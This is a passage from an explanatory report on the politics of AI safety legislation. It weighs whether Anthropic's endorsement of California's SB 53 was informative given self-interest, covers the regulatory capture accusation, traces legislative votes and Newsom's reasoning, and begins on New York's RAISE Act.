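Leading the Future copied the strategy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Transformer reported that the campaign against Bores was likewise meant to show other candidates the danger of opposing Silicon Valley. Bores warned that the campaign would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI.

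The warning came too late to affect SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed 11 months before Leading the Future launched. It also did not stop Newsom from signing SB 53 a month after the launch, or Hochul from signing the RAISE Act weeks after the group picked Bores as its first target. But a governor who signs a bill takes a different risk from a little-known legislator who sponsors one and hopes to run for Congress. Such a legislator would have noticed the $8 million campaign against Bores.

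The same legislator would also have noticed that Bores's allies spent more than twice as much as his attackers. Transformer argued that Anthropic's apparent backing gave politicians "cover" to support stronger rules without fearing for their seats. The restriction on Anthropic's money made that cover less secure than it looked, but the Public First network still provided over $13 million. This is the strongest sign that politicians could see from the spending that the industry was divided, though they could not count on such help in every race. The spending provided no new evidence about whether state laws slow developers down.

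By the autumn, division within OpenAI was also reducing the money behind the threat. The Brockmans cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees who favoured stricter regulation criticised them, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026), a Greek report that drew on MarketWatch. Critics of Leading the Future told MarketWatch that candidates no longer wanted its support because AI had become so unpopular. Arab48 cited a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in which about three-quarters said that backing from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to support a candidate.

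Even the example that had inspired Leading the Future looked less frightening by then, because Sherrod Brown had won a Senate seat in Ohio in November 2026 after a campaign that drew on voters' unease about data centers.

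## Does self-interest make a company's support worthless as evidence?

Self-interest makes a company's support for regulation weaker evidence, but doesn't usually make it worthless. Most companies oppose rules on themselves whether the rules are crippling or merely annoying, so legislators learn more from a company's support than from its opposition. The main exception is a company that expects to profit because a law will hurt its rivals more. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of something similar. SB 53 gave Anthropic few ways to profit at its rivals' expense, but Anthropic's endorsement of it is much better evidence about the company's own costs than about its rivals' costs.

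### Why support is more informative than opposition

People often give extra credit to a statement against interest, a claim that seems to hurt the speaker. In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Calvert (1985) studied the related problem of how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. Calvert assumed only that the decision maker wants the best result, and showed that consulting advisers with a known leaning can be sensible, even when their advice is no easier to get than anyone else's.

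*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied this model to foreign policy. If a general who nearly always wants to attack advises against an attack, the president learns that it looks bad even to someone inclined to favor it. The same advice from a neutral adviser would not show that.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to a company that dislikes regulation. If it endorses a bill that would regulate it, the bill is probably light by the company's own standards. If it opposes the bill, legislators learn little, because they already knew the company dislikes regulation.

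An endorsement therefore reveals more when people didn't expect it from the company. Meta had campaigned against SB 1047, so an endorsement of SB 53 from Meta before the vote would have been stronger evidence than Anthropic's. Anthropic already had a reputation for being unusually worried about catastrophic risk. Someone who believes Anthropic always wants more regulation would learn almost nothing from its support for SB 53.

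### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a legislator thinks a proposed law is equally likely to seriously handicap American developers or to burden them only lightly. A developer would support the law 5% of the time if the handicap were serious and 30% of the time if the burden were light, and would otherwise oppose it.

Out of 200 such laws, 100 of each kind, the developer would support 5 harmful ones and 30 light ones, so about 14% of the 35 laws it supports would be harmful. It would oppose the other 95 harmful laws and 70 light ones, so about 58% of the 165 laws it opposes would be harmful. Its support has therefore lowered the legislator's estimate that the law is harmful from 50% to about 14%, while its opposition would have raised that estimate only to about 58%.

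A hidden motive changes the result by making the developer more willing to support a harmful law. In the second row below, the developer would gain from its rivals' costs. In the third, it wants to be known for caring about safety, which makes it more willing to support either kind of law.

| Hidden motive | Supports a harmful law | Supports a light law | Chance the law is harmful, after support | Chance the law is harmful, after opposition |
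|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 30% | 14% | 58% |
| Gain from rivals' costs | 20% | 30% | 40% | 53% |
| Reputation for safety | 20% | 45% | 31% | 59% |

The developer's support is still slightly reassuring, even if the developer has a motive to hurt its rivals. It is worthless as evidence only if the developer is equally likely to support harmful laws and light ones. If the developer were more likely to support the harmful ones, legislators should treat its endorsement as a warning.

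A legislator's view after an endorsement also depends on their view before it. Someone who was 80% sure that the law was a serious handicap would be 40% sure after an endorsement from a company with no hidden motive, and about 73% sure after one from a company that might gain from its rivals' costs. Two reasonable legislators who started with different views could therefore hear the same endorsement and vote differently.

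An unselfish motive would also raise the 5% figure. A developer that sincerely fears catastrophe might support a law it expects to be very expensive because it thinks the safety is worth the price. So even if Anthropic's defenders are right that it means what it says about safety, its sincerity doesn't make its endorsement stronger evidence that SB 53 is cheap to comply with.

Anthropic's record suggests that its support for a safety law depends on what the law requires. Its support grew as the burden shrank between the first version of SB 1047 and SB 53, and legislators should want that pattern from a company whose endorsement they treat as evidence about cost. But Anthropic was presumably judging the burden on itself, so its record is weaker evidence of how it weighs the burden on OpenAI or Google.

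Unlike the developers in the example, real ones can also stay silent. If Anthropic's large rivals had thought SB 53 would cripple them, at least one would probably have opposed it under its own name, so their silence is mild evidence that the bill's requirements were light. The evidence is only mild because trade associations that included some of these rivals were already opposing the bill.

### Sacks's accusation

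On 14 October 2025, fifteen days after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks responded on X to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture means that a regulated company shapes regulation for its own advantage. Sacks also claimed that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

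The second claim is hard to believe. Legislators across the country were considering AI bills, and in California Scott Wiener had written SB 1047 before Anthropic said anything favourable about it. Anthropic influenced both of his bills, but it was not the reason he wanted a law.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

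Amodei published a longer reply a week after the post. He didn't name Sacks, but Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that the accusation had prompted the reply. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies in order to protect startups, and had "proposed an early version of it". He added that Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of startups and that they were among its most important customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us".

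Sacks's complaint was about startups, and the sentences that news outlets quoted did not mention China. Amodei brought up the race objection himself, writing that he had heard arguments that state regulation could "hand China the lead". He replied that the real risk was the sale of American chips to Chinese data centres, not "a single state law that only applies to the largest companies".

This is a weak answer to the race objection. Chip sales might well help China more than SB 53 does, but the law could still do some harm, and California legislators don't control chip exports. The exemption for smaller companies doesn't do much to answer the objection either, since the largest developers compete most directly with China. Amodei's point about the exemption is a good reply to Sacks's complaint about startups, but he used it against a different argument.

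Sacks had interests of his own. Gizmodo pointed out that he was a venture capitalist who had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Those interests are a reason to check his accusation, but they don't make it false, just as Anthropic's interests don't make its claims about SB 53 false.

### How a company can profit from its own regulation

Sacks's accusation draws on a respectable economic idea. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how a dominant company can gain by making its competitors' business more expensive, even if none of them goes bankrupt. They wrote that a compulsory product standard might shut rivals out "while being virtually costless" to the company that wanted it.

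When a rule makes each extra unit more expensive for smaller rivals to produce, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant company can then charge more, sell more, or both. Under Salop and Scheffman's test, it gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost, even though it must obey the rule too.

In 2004, for example, Colorado voters approved a renewable energy requirement over the opposition of Xcel Energy, the state's largest electricity provider. Xcel then found that it could comply fairly easily, while the rule was a much greater burden on its main competitors, which ran older natural gas plants. By 2007 Xcel was campaigning for a stricter requirement. A legislator who inferred from Xcel's support that the new rule was cheap for everybody would have been wrong.

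Campaigners' support can make a self-interested company look better than it deserves. In *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, Yandle warns that consumer and environmental groups often support an industry's position without understanding how it will harm competition, and that rules presented as a way to "level the playing field" can instead favor some competitors. Anthropic used almost the same phrase when it endorsed SB 53, and its allies included nonprofits such as Encode. A sincere company would probably use the phrase too, so the resemblance proves nothing about SB 53, but it shows why the sponsors' good intentions can't settle the question.

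### Could SB 53 work this way?

SB 53 is poorly suited to raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman's mechanism relies mainly on costs that grow with output, such as wages or fuel, and Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrates on these variable costs. Writing a safety framework costs a developer roughly the same whether it has a million customers or a hundred million. Such a fixed cost gives a rival little reason to raise its prices or serve fewer people.

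Fixed costs can still hurt competition by driving out weak companies or deterring new ones. But the companies most likely to be deterred are small, and SB 53 exempts them from its heavier duties. A startup that grows past the threshold will have to write a full framework, and by then it can afford the staff to do it. The exemption is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic wanted a barrier to startups.

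Anthropic was well above the threshold. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that its annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. The law's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.014% of $7 billion. A fine that size seems unlikely to put Google or OpenAI at a disadvantage, though a company that kept breaking the law could be fined many times and would also have to explain itself in public.

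Rivals would be more likely to notice a delay. If OpenAI had to hold back a model for a month because its safety report was unfinished, Anthropic could win some of its customers in the meantime. Anthropic already published a safety framework and model reports, so it was well placed to have its paperwork ready. This advantage is the strongest part of the capture charge. But most of its large rivals published them too, though less consistently, and a month's delay is more plausible at a company that had neglected them. Any advantage Anthropic had over OpenAI or Google was therefore probably small.

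A company can also support a light law to prevent a heavier one. Anthropic had spent part of 2024 arguing against SB 1047's more intrusive rules, and could have supported SB 53 to keep them from returning. That motive would be self-interested, but it would make the endorsement better evidence that SB 53 was light, because a company has no reason to accept one heavy burden to avoid another. Anthropic also helped Wiener's office draft the bill, which likewise suggests that the burden on Anthropic was light, since a company that helps write a law will probably find it bearable, though its rivals may not.

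### Would Anthropic risk losing to China?

Anthropic's supporters might argue that the charge of regulatory capture conflicts with the race objection. A law that gave Chinese developers the lead would hurt Anthropic along with its American rivals, so no self-interested company would support it.

This argument is too hasty. In one textbook model, companies sell the same product, each decides how much to produce, and a law raises American companies' unit costs. With only two companies, both American, one of them profits from the law if its rival's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. If a Chinese company not covered by the law also competes, the rival's unit cost has to rise by more than three times as much.

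With more American rivals to take customers from, the company needs a smaller advantage. If there are six American companies and no foreign ones, it profits when the average cost increase for the other five is more than 1.2 times its own. With four Chinese companies in the market as well, that figure rises to two. (In each case, the rivals' cost increases added together must exceed the company's own increase multiplied by the total number of companies.)

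Chinese competition therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for a company to profit from burdening its American rivals. In the extreme case, a company that already complies and faces no new costs gains from any burden on its rivals, however many Chinese companies there are. America as a whole could lose ground to China while that company did better than before.

For SB 53 to fit this description, it would have to be expensive for OpenAI, Google and Meta but cheap for Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta both praised the law after Newsom signed it, which suggests that it isn't expensive for them. The model also exaggerates the danger because it treats the law's burden as a cost on every unit sold, while the cost of SB 53's paperwork mostly doesn't depend on sales.

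The model also leaves out time. If Chinese developers built clearly better models, Anthropic could lose customers for years, whatever it had gained from OpenAI in the meantime. Burdening its American rivals would be a good strategy only if Anthropic cared little about Chinese competition or did not believe the law would help China.

Anthropic has said that it cares about American leadership in AI. In its response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, it called strict export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps for securing American AI leadership". Its head of national security, Chhabra, testified on the subject to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). Two days later Amodei met administration officials and senators in Washington. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour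 in DC* that one area where Amodei agreed with Trump was the importance of America and its allies winning the race.

Such statements are easy for a company to make, and export controls would suit Anthropic commercially because they leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips. Its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control is better evidence, because a company that saw no threat from Chinese rivals would have less reason to turn away their business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to have imposed such a restriction and that it was "forgoing significant short-term revenue", though he gave no figure.

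But Anthropic may be less exposed to Chinese competition than the country is. Amodei mentions in his statement a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, and says that Claude runs on classified government networks. No Chinese developer is likely to win such contracts, even with a better model. Anthropic could sincerely want America to stay ahead and still have less to lose than an American company that competes with Chinese open-source models around the world. Its willingness to accept SB 53 is therefore weaker evidence about how much the law would burden a company like that.

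### Do politicians respond to endorsements?

Research on how legislators behave in practice suggests that endorsements influence them, though often for reasons other than the information those endorsements contain about a bill's costs.

The largest relevant study, *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019), uses nearly 94,000 letters that House members emailed to their colleagues between 1999 and 2010, many of them asking for support for bills. It identifies 6,633 bills that the letters promoted, only 27% of which had letters naming any interest group as a supporter. The study compares these endorsements with the number of cosponsors each bill gained, whether the bill got out of committee and whether the House passed it.

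An endorsement from a well-connected group helped a bill most at the beginning, when members of Congress had many bills to consider and little information about them. The researchers measured connections by which groups had signed the same Supreme Court briefs. Later, the number of groups supporting a bill mattered more, and bills with more endorsements and cosponsors were more likely to pass. One congressional aide told the researchers that if an industry backs a bill, "that's the easiest way to get cosponsors".

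These results suggest that a single endorsement like Anthropic's helps most early, while a bill's sponsor is still gathering support. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 near the end of the legislative process, when a broad coalition should have mattered more, based on these results. But groups may choose to endorse bills that already look likely to succeed, in which case the results would overstate the effect of endorsements. A state legislature may also work differently from the House.

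The study has a more serious limitation as evidence about a divided industry, because the researchers removed letters that opposed bills and so could not test what happens when one company supports a bill and its competitors' trade association fights it. They noted that a large association may avoid endorsing a bill if that would mean taking sides among its members. TechNet, which had counted Anthropic as a member in 2024, was less cautious about SB 53. The researchers also reported that earlier work had found only limited evidence that joining a lobbying coalition affects policy outcomes.

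Endorsements can be useful even to legislators who learn nothing from them about a bill's cost. *Party Differences in Response to Interest Group Signals* (Love 2021) describes how legislators can use a coalition of groups to judge whether supporting a bill will help them win elections. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues write that a member who cares about a group's approval will know that a bill it endorses is "safe" to support. Whether Anthropic was trying to capture its regulator hardly matters for this purpose, because a legislator can tell voters either way that a leading AI company supports the bill.

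Politicians also don't seem to discount self-interested arguments as much as one might expect. Cruz (2026), in *Unreliable yet influential?*, surveyed about 300 elected officials in Chile in 2022. On a seven-point credibility scale, they gave interest groups an average of 4.3, compared with 5.5 for an academic and a government agency. An association of private banks scored lowest, at 3.6.

Cruz then gave the officials short descriptions of three invented policies, on housing, nuclear energy and banking. Everyone read the same arguments for and against each policy, but Cruz randomly varied who made the argument against it. The source made no statistically significant difference in any of the three cases. Officials rated the housing policy 5.5 out of 10 when the criticism came from an academic and 5.4 when it came from an invented housing association, although they trusted the academic more.

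If Californian politicians behave the same way, the race objection could persuade them even when it comes from companies they distrust. But the experiment was small, and only about 13% of the officials Cruz contacted took part. The nuclear policy scored 4.3 or 3.8 depending on the source, and a larger sample might have shown that this half-point difference was real. Cruz also did not test a group that argued against its apparent interest, which is the case most like Anthropic's endorsement. Cruz suggests that an unexpected position, such as a business lobby supporting higher taxes on its own sector, might have a stronger effect.

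The fight over climate legislation in 2009 shows that a split in an industry doesn't guarantee a bill will become law. The aluminium producer Alcoa joined BP, Duke Energy and others in a group whose draft became the model for a bill to limit carbon emissions nationally. Noranda, one of Alcoa's main American competitors, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico if it became law. The House passed the bill that June, but it was never enacted. Members of the House committee that wrote it had voted along party lines, even though companies in nearly every industry were giving money to both sides.

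## Did California's legislators and governor give weight to the split?

There is little sign that California's legislators or governor gave weight to the split. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the bill had already passed the Senate and six committees with only one vote against it. Assembly staff then made Anthropic's letter the main argument for the bill in their briefings to members, so they evidently considered it persuasive. But in the bill analyses and official press releases, no legislator said that the endorsement had changed a vote. Governor Newsom cited his own experts' report and the lack of federal rules as his reasons for signing, and did not mention Anthropic or China.

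### Which votes came before the endorsement?

The vote counts below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a tracking site's record of the bill.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | What the bill contained |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Senate passes it, 37–0 | Whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster |
| 16 July | Assembly privacy committee, 10–0 | Published safety protocols and model reports, audits from 2030, a $100 million revenue threshold, fines of up to $10 million |
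| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee, 11–1 | Revenue threshold raised to $500 million |
| 5 September | Assembly amends it for the last time | No audits, fines of up to $1 million |
| 8 September | Anthropic endorses it | Unchanged |
| 11 September | Assembly privacy committee, 12–1 | Unchanged |
| 12 September | Assembly passes it, 59–7 | Unchanged |
| 13 September | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 29–8 | Unchanged |
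| 29 September | Newsom signs it | Unchanged |

Anthropic endorsed a finished text. Its endorsement could still affect votes, but not the wording of the bill.

The Senate's unanimous vote in May was on whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a proposed computing cluster for researchers and startups. Wiener did not add the duties to publish safety documents until July, so the vote does not show that senators supported those duties.

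The privacy committee's vote on 16 July is better evidence. Its staff described a stricter bill than the one Newsom signed in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for that hearing. Their summary named several advocacy groups as supporters but no AI developer. Ten members voted for the bill and none against, although five did not vote. Legislators who would back the heavier version without a developer's support probably did not need Anthropic to talk them into the lighter one. (A committee vote is a smaller commitment than a floor vote, since a member can let a bill proceed and oppose it later.)

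More legislators voted against the bill after the endorsement than before it. In the Senate, votes against rose from zero to eight, but the bill had become much more substantial by then, so the increase doesn't mean the endorsement backfired. The privacy committee's votes are a fairer comparison because both were on the same basic duties. In September, two more members voted yes than in July, one voted no, and only two did not vote. The endorsement could have produced the two extra yes votes, but so could the amendments or better attendance.

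### What members read about Anthropic

The Assembly's briefings on the bill changed after 8 September. The floor analysis of the 2 September version, California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), included only one letter of support, from the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors. In the analysis of the 5 September version, staff replaced it with Anthropic's letter. The privacy committee's staff also printed Anthropic's letter in their analysis for the 11 September hearing, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Its opening summary lists Anthropic, "a frontier model developer", among the bill's supporters, alongside civil society groups, unions and AI safety groups.

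This is the best evidence that anyone in the legislature gave weight to Anthropic's position. The Secure AI Project had already written that SB 53 required little beyond what companies were doing voluntarily. Anthropic made much the same claim about cost, so the staff kept that argument but cited Anthropic instead. They may have thought that members were more likely to believe a company the law would cover than a group campaigning for it.

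Staff also changed which opposition letter they quoted. The earlier floor analysis quoted the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which warned that uncertainty about the bill's definitions "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad" and that publishing detailed reports would erode a developer's competitive edge. This is the closest the official analyses come to the race objection, though the group did not mention China.

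In the new analysis, staff printed the joint letter from CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which cited DeepSeek as a reason to cover more developers. The letter quoted a passage in which Newsom's experts had used the Chinese company to show that small firms can build influential and potentially risky models.

The staff had marked cuts at the beginning and end of the joint letter, so the groups may have raised the race objection in a passage that members did not see. The groups' July letter makes this less likely, because it used DeepSeek for the same purpose. The staff probably replaced the Chamber of Progress's letter for a practical reason. That letter attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the September bill, while the joint letter addressed the latest amendments.

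The committee's staff did not discuss the race objection themselves. They listed DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model, along with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but did not consider whether the bill would help DeepSeek catch up or whether California could enforce it against the company.

Senators' official briefing, by contrast, contained the nearest thing to the race objection and no sign that a frontier developer disagreed with it. Office of Senate Floor Analyses staff finished the briefing late on 12 September, using a list of supporters they had verified on 9 September. Anthropic is not on the list, although it had endorsed the bill on 8 September. Staff printed the old letters from the Secure AI Project and the Chamber of Progress.

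The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 in 2024 and SB 53 by 59 to 7 a year later. The Senate vote barely changed, from 29–9 to 29–8. In this rough comparison, support grew in the Assembly, whose briefing featured Anthropic, and stayed flat in the Senate, whose briefing left Anthropic out.

That pattern is what one would expect if the endorsement had mattered, but it is weak evidence. An election had changed the Assembly's membership in between, and SB 53 was a much lighter bill. Senators could also have learned of the endorsement from the news or from Wiener, a fellow senator.

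Neither chamber had an estimate of what the bill would cost developers. The Senate's briefing estimated the state Justice Department's costs at about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff. Fiscal analyses normally cover only public money, but the lack of a figure for developers left members to choose between supporters' assurance that companies already did most of the work the bill required and the Chamber of Progress's warning of a "heavy administrative burden" on startups, though the bill exempted most startups from its main duties.

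### What Newsom and Wiener said

Newsom came closest to discussing the industry's views on 24 September, in a public conversation with Bill Clinton in New York. He said he had a bill on his desk that struck the right balance, and added, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry." Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025) reported that he did not name the bill and that his office declined to clarify. However, a report syndicated by ArcaMax identified it as SB 53.

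If Newsom did mean SB 53, his remark shows that companies had some influence on the bill. But he spoke of "industry" as a single party to a negotiation. He did not say that some developers supported the bill and others opposed it, or that a developer's support had reassured him about the cost.

Newsom signed the bill five days later. In his one-page message to the Senate, *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he called his experts' report a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI and noted that there were no national safety standards. He also addressed the patchwork objection, writing that if Congress adopted standards at least as protective as California's, the state should align its law with them so that businesses would not face duplicate or conflicting rules.

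Newsom did not answer the race objection in that message. He said the law would help protect national security, whereas opponents of SB 1047 had argued a year earlier that regulation would weaken it.

The Office of the Governor's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), says more about competition. It says California has 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, a figure Newsom had also used when he vetoed SB 1047. It compares the state's share of American AI job postings, 15.7%, with 8.8% in Texas and 5.8% in New York, and names no other rivals. According to Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025), Newsom said the law would not hurt the state's homegrown industry. He therefore rejected the claim that SB 53 would do economic damage, but he was talking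 about California's position.

The governor's release mentions America's lead only once, in a statement from the three experts who ran his working group. They wrote that AI policy should keep "America at the forefront of technology", and they evidently thought SB 53 could do that.

Wiener also wrote, in the statement he supplied for the Assembly's analyses, that SB 53 would "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success". He did not cite Anthropic's experience as evidence. In the governor's press release, he credited Newsom with convening the experts and "working with us to refine the legislation".

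The absence of Anthropic's endorsement is more surprising in *What They Are Saying*, a release that Senator Scott Wiener's office issued while Newsom was deciding. The release quotes eight supporters, including professors, startup founders and the head of a foundation, but nobody from a frontier developer. It names Anthropic only in a list of companies that had made voluntary safety commitments and in a quotation from the working group about risks that developers had reported. The release was an obvious place to use the endorsement if Wiener thought it was his best argument with the governor.

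Some of the bill's other supporters didn't mention the split either. The coalition letter that Encode helped organise on 24 September relied on the experts' report and a comparison with social media. A company's endorsement would have fitted awkwardly in that letter, because the coalition warned Newsom that the firms behind social media were now leading the race to build advanced AI.

Newsom's silence is weak evidence by itself. He had just told an audience that he did not submit to industry, and praising a company for backing the bill would have undercut that claim. Wiener may also have preferred to mention Anthropic to the governor's staff in private. The reasons the two men gave publicly did not include a developer's support.

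Reporters were more willing to link SB 53's success to the companies. KQED's headline called the bill "tailored to meet tech industry tastes". Becker's Hospital Review, relaying Politico, reported that Wiener had revised his earlier bill and gained support from some AI companies, including Anthropic. The Hill noted that SB 53 had a better reception than SB 1047, which several California Democrats in Congress had criticised, and then mentioned Anthropic's endorsement. These accounts are plausible, but they are the reporters' interpretations, as is StateScoop's explanation that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 because he feared it would drive talent and investment elsewhere. In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate.

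### What changed between the veto and the signature?

Newsom vetoed one of Wiener's bills and signed another a year later, so a good explanation has to identify something that changed in between.

SB 53 never included SB 1047's power to block a release, and the legislature weakened the bill further in its final weeks. It dropped the audits and let developers send their assessments of internal risks to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. It also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the attorney general's power to redefine which companies the law covers. In the most direct official statement about how industry views affected SB 53, the committee's staff wrote that the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

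The cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million was a smaller concession than it sounds, because the $10 million maximum in the July version applied only to a developer that repeatedly and knowingly broke the law in a way that created a serious danger. A first violation of that kind carried a maximum of $1 million. For an honest mistake that endangered nobody, such as a late report, the limit was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it. The final law replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million, with fines adjusted for severity and no grace period. A developer that makes minor errors could in theory be worse off under the final law, which is why the trade groups complained about fines for paperwork.

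Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold, which exempted more companies from the heavier duties. The amendments did not address Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047, which the business groups had quoted to the legislature in July 2025, but he signed SB 53 anyway.

The second change was the report from Newsom's experts. He set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after the veto, under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It did not endorse any bill, but it recommended a policy of "trust but verify":

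- developers should disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and what they find before releasing a model;
- they should report serious incidents, and users should be able to report them voluntarily;
- whistleblowers should have protection even when the danger they report is not illegal;
- independent evaluators should check developers' claims.

SB 53 follows the first three recommendations closely. It departs from the fourth by requiring developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. It also goes against the experts' advice on coverage. They cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, partly because such thresholds can miss small companies with powerful models.

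The working group's report therefore explains the basic design of SB 53 much better than it explains the last two amendments, which made the law easier on industry by dropping the audits and raising the revenue threshold. The report also gave Newsom a reason to act that he had lacked in 2024, when he refused to accept a law without an empirical analysis behind it. Newsom himself gave this explanation more clearly than any of the others.

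The experts did rely on the industry for evidence of danger. They wrote that evidence of risk had grown even since their March draft, and said of developers including OpenAI and Anthropic that their "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps". The two companies' disclosures agreed on this point, and that agreement helped the case for a law. The experts also argued that publishing safety measures could start a "race to the top" among companies, because rivals and the public would notice who was cutting corners. That argument is about competition between developers who all have to publish, and it doesn't settle what happens if foreign developers ignore the law.

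Anthropic itself relied on the experts, telling the Assembly that SB 53 was in keeping with the working group's approach. The governor had commissioned the group's report, so an endorsement that partly repeated its advice would have added less for him than an independent argument.

Opposition from business was also quieter than in 2024. In August of that year the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix SB 1047. A year later the Chamber asked for specific changes to SB 53 and thanked Wiener for earlier ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, but none of them registered opposition to SB 53, so Newsom could sign it without publicly overruling any large developer.

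The opposition had not disappeared. Government Technology reported a "last-ditch lobbying effort" by industry groups that had more than $200 million in funding between them, though they were not necessarily spending it on SB 53. Newsom signed the bill despite this pressure. The opposition was quieter partly because the bill was narrower, so the two explanations overlap.

Inaction in Congress explains less than Newsom's statements suggest. His office blamed the "failure of the federal government" to pass a sensible AI policy, but Congress had not passed one in 2024 either, when he vetoed SB 1047. His expectations of the federal government do seem to have changed. His veto message cited guidance that a federal institute was preparing on national security risks. By September 2025 he was writing about the lack of national standards and presenting California's law as a blueprint for others. Federal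 inaction gave him a reason to want some state law, but it can't explain why he preferred this law to SB 1047.

Anthropic's position had also changed, from hedged approval of SB 1047 to clear endorsement of SB 53. The endorsement's most likely effect was to make signing the bill politically safer, as the research on congressional endorsements would predict. Newsom could expect at least one leading developer to applaud him, and on the day he signed, Anthropic's Jack Clark praised the law for balancing public safety with continued innovation. Such support would have been useful to a governor worried about looking hostile to the industry, even if he learned nothing from it about China or the cost of compliance.

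The public disagreement between developers had also been much sharper over SB 1047, and that was the bill Newsom vetoed.

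## Did the pattern hold in New York, Illinois and California's later bills?

The pattern mostly held. New York, Illinois and California enacted further AI safety laws in 2025 and 2026, and their governors mainly cited safety and federal inaction, as Newsom had before. The developers' positions changed more. Anthropic had been the only frontier developer to endorse SB 53, but OpenAI joined it in supporting later bills in Illinois and California. Both companies also welcomed New York's RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul had rewritten it to resemble SB 53. The Illinois bill is a better test of their positions because it required annual outside audits, a duty that California had dropped.

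### The bill that New York's legislature passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, three months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which would have required developers to write safety plans, review them every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

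An important provision of the bill, closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests showed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described this as a way of forcing companies to follow their own policies. The bill also covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, whatever their revenue, so it would have applied to a company that had nothing to sell yet, as was thought to be true of Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence.

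Anthropic did not back the RAISE Act at this stage, so Hochul could not cite the company in defence of the stricter text. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that some of the bill's key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The second complaint is hard to follow given the $100 million threshold, unless he meant well-funded startups like Sutskever's.

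Bores told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies a draft about a year before the fight reached Hochul, and a second draft before he introduced the bill. He said some groups responded with "very substantive engagement", while Californian venture capital groups offered no real edits and later paid to oppose the bill. If his account is right, the industry was split over whether to negotiate even before any company took a public position.

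### Opponents worried mostly about New York

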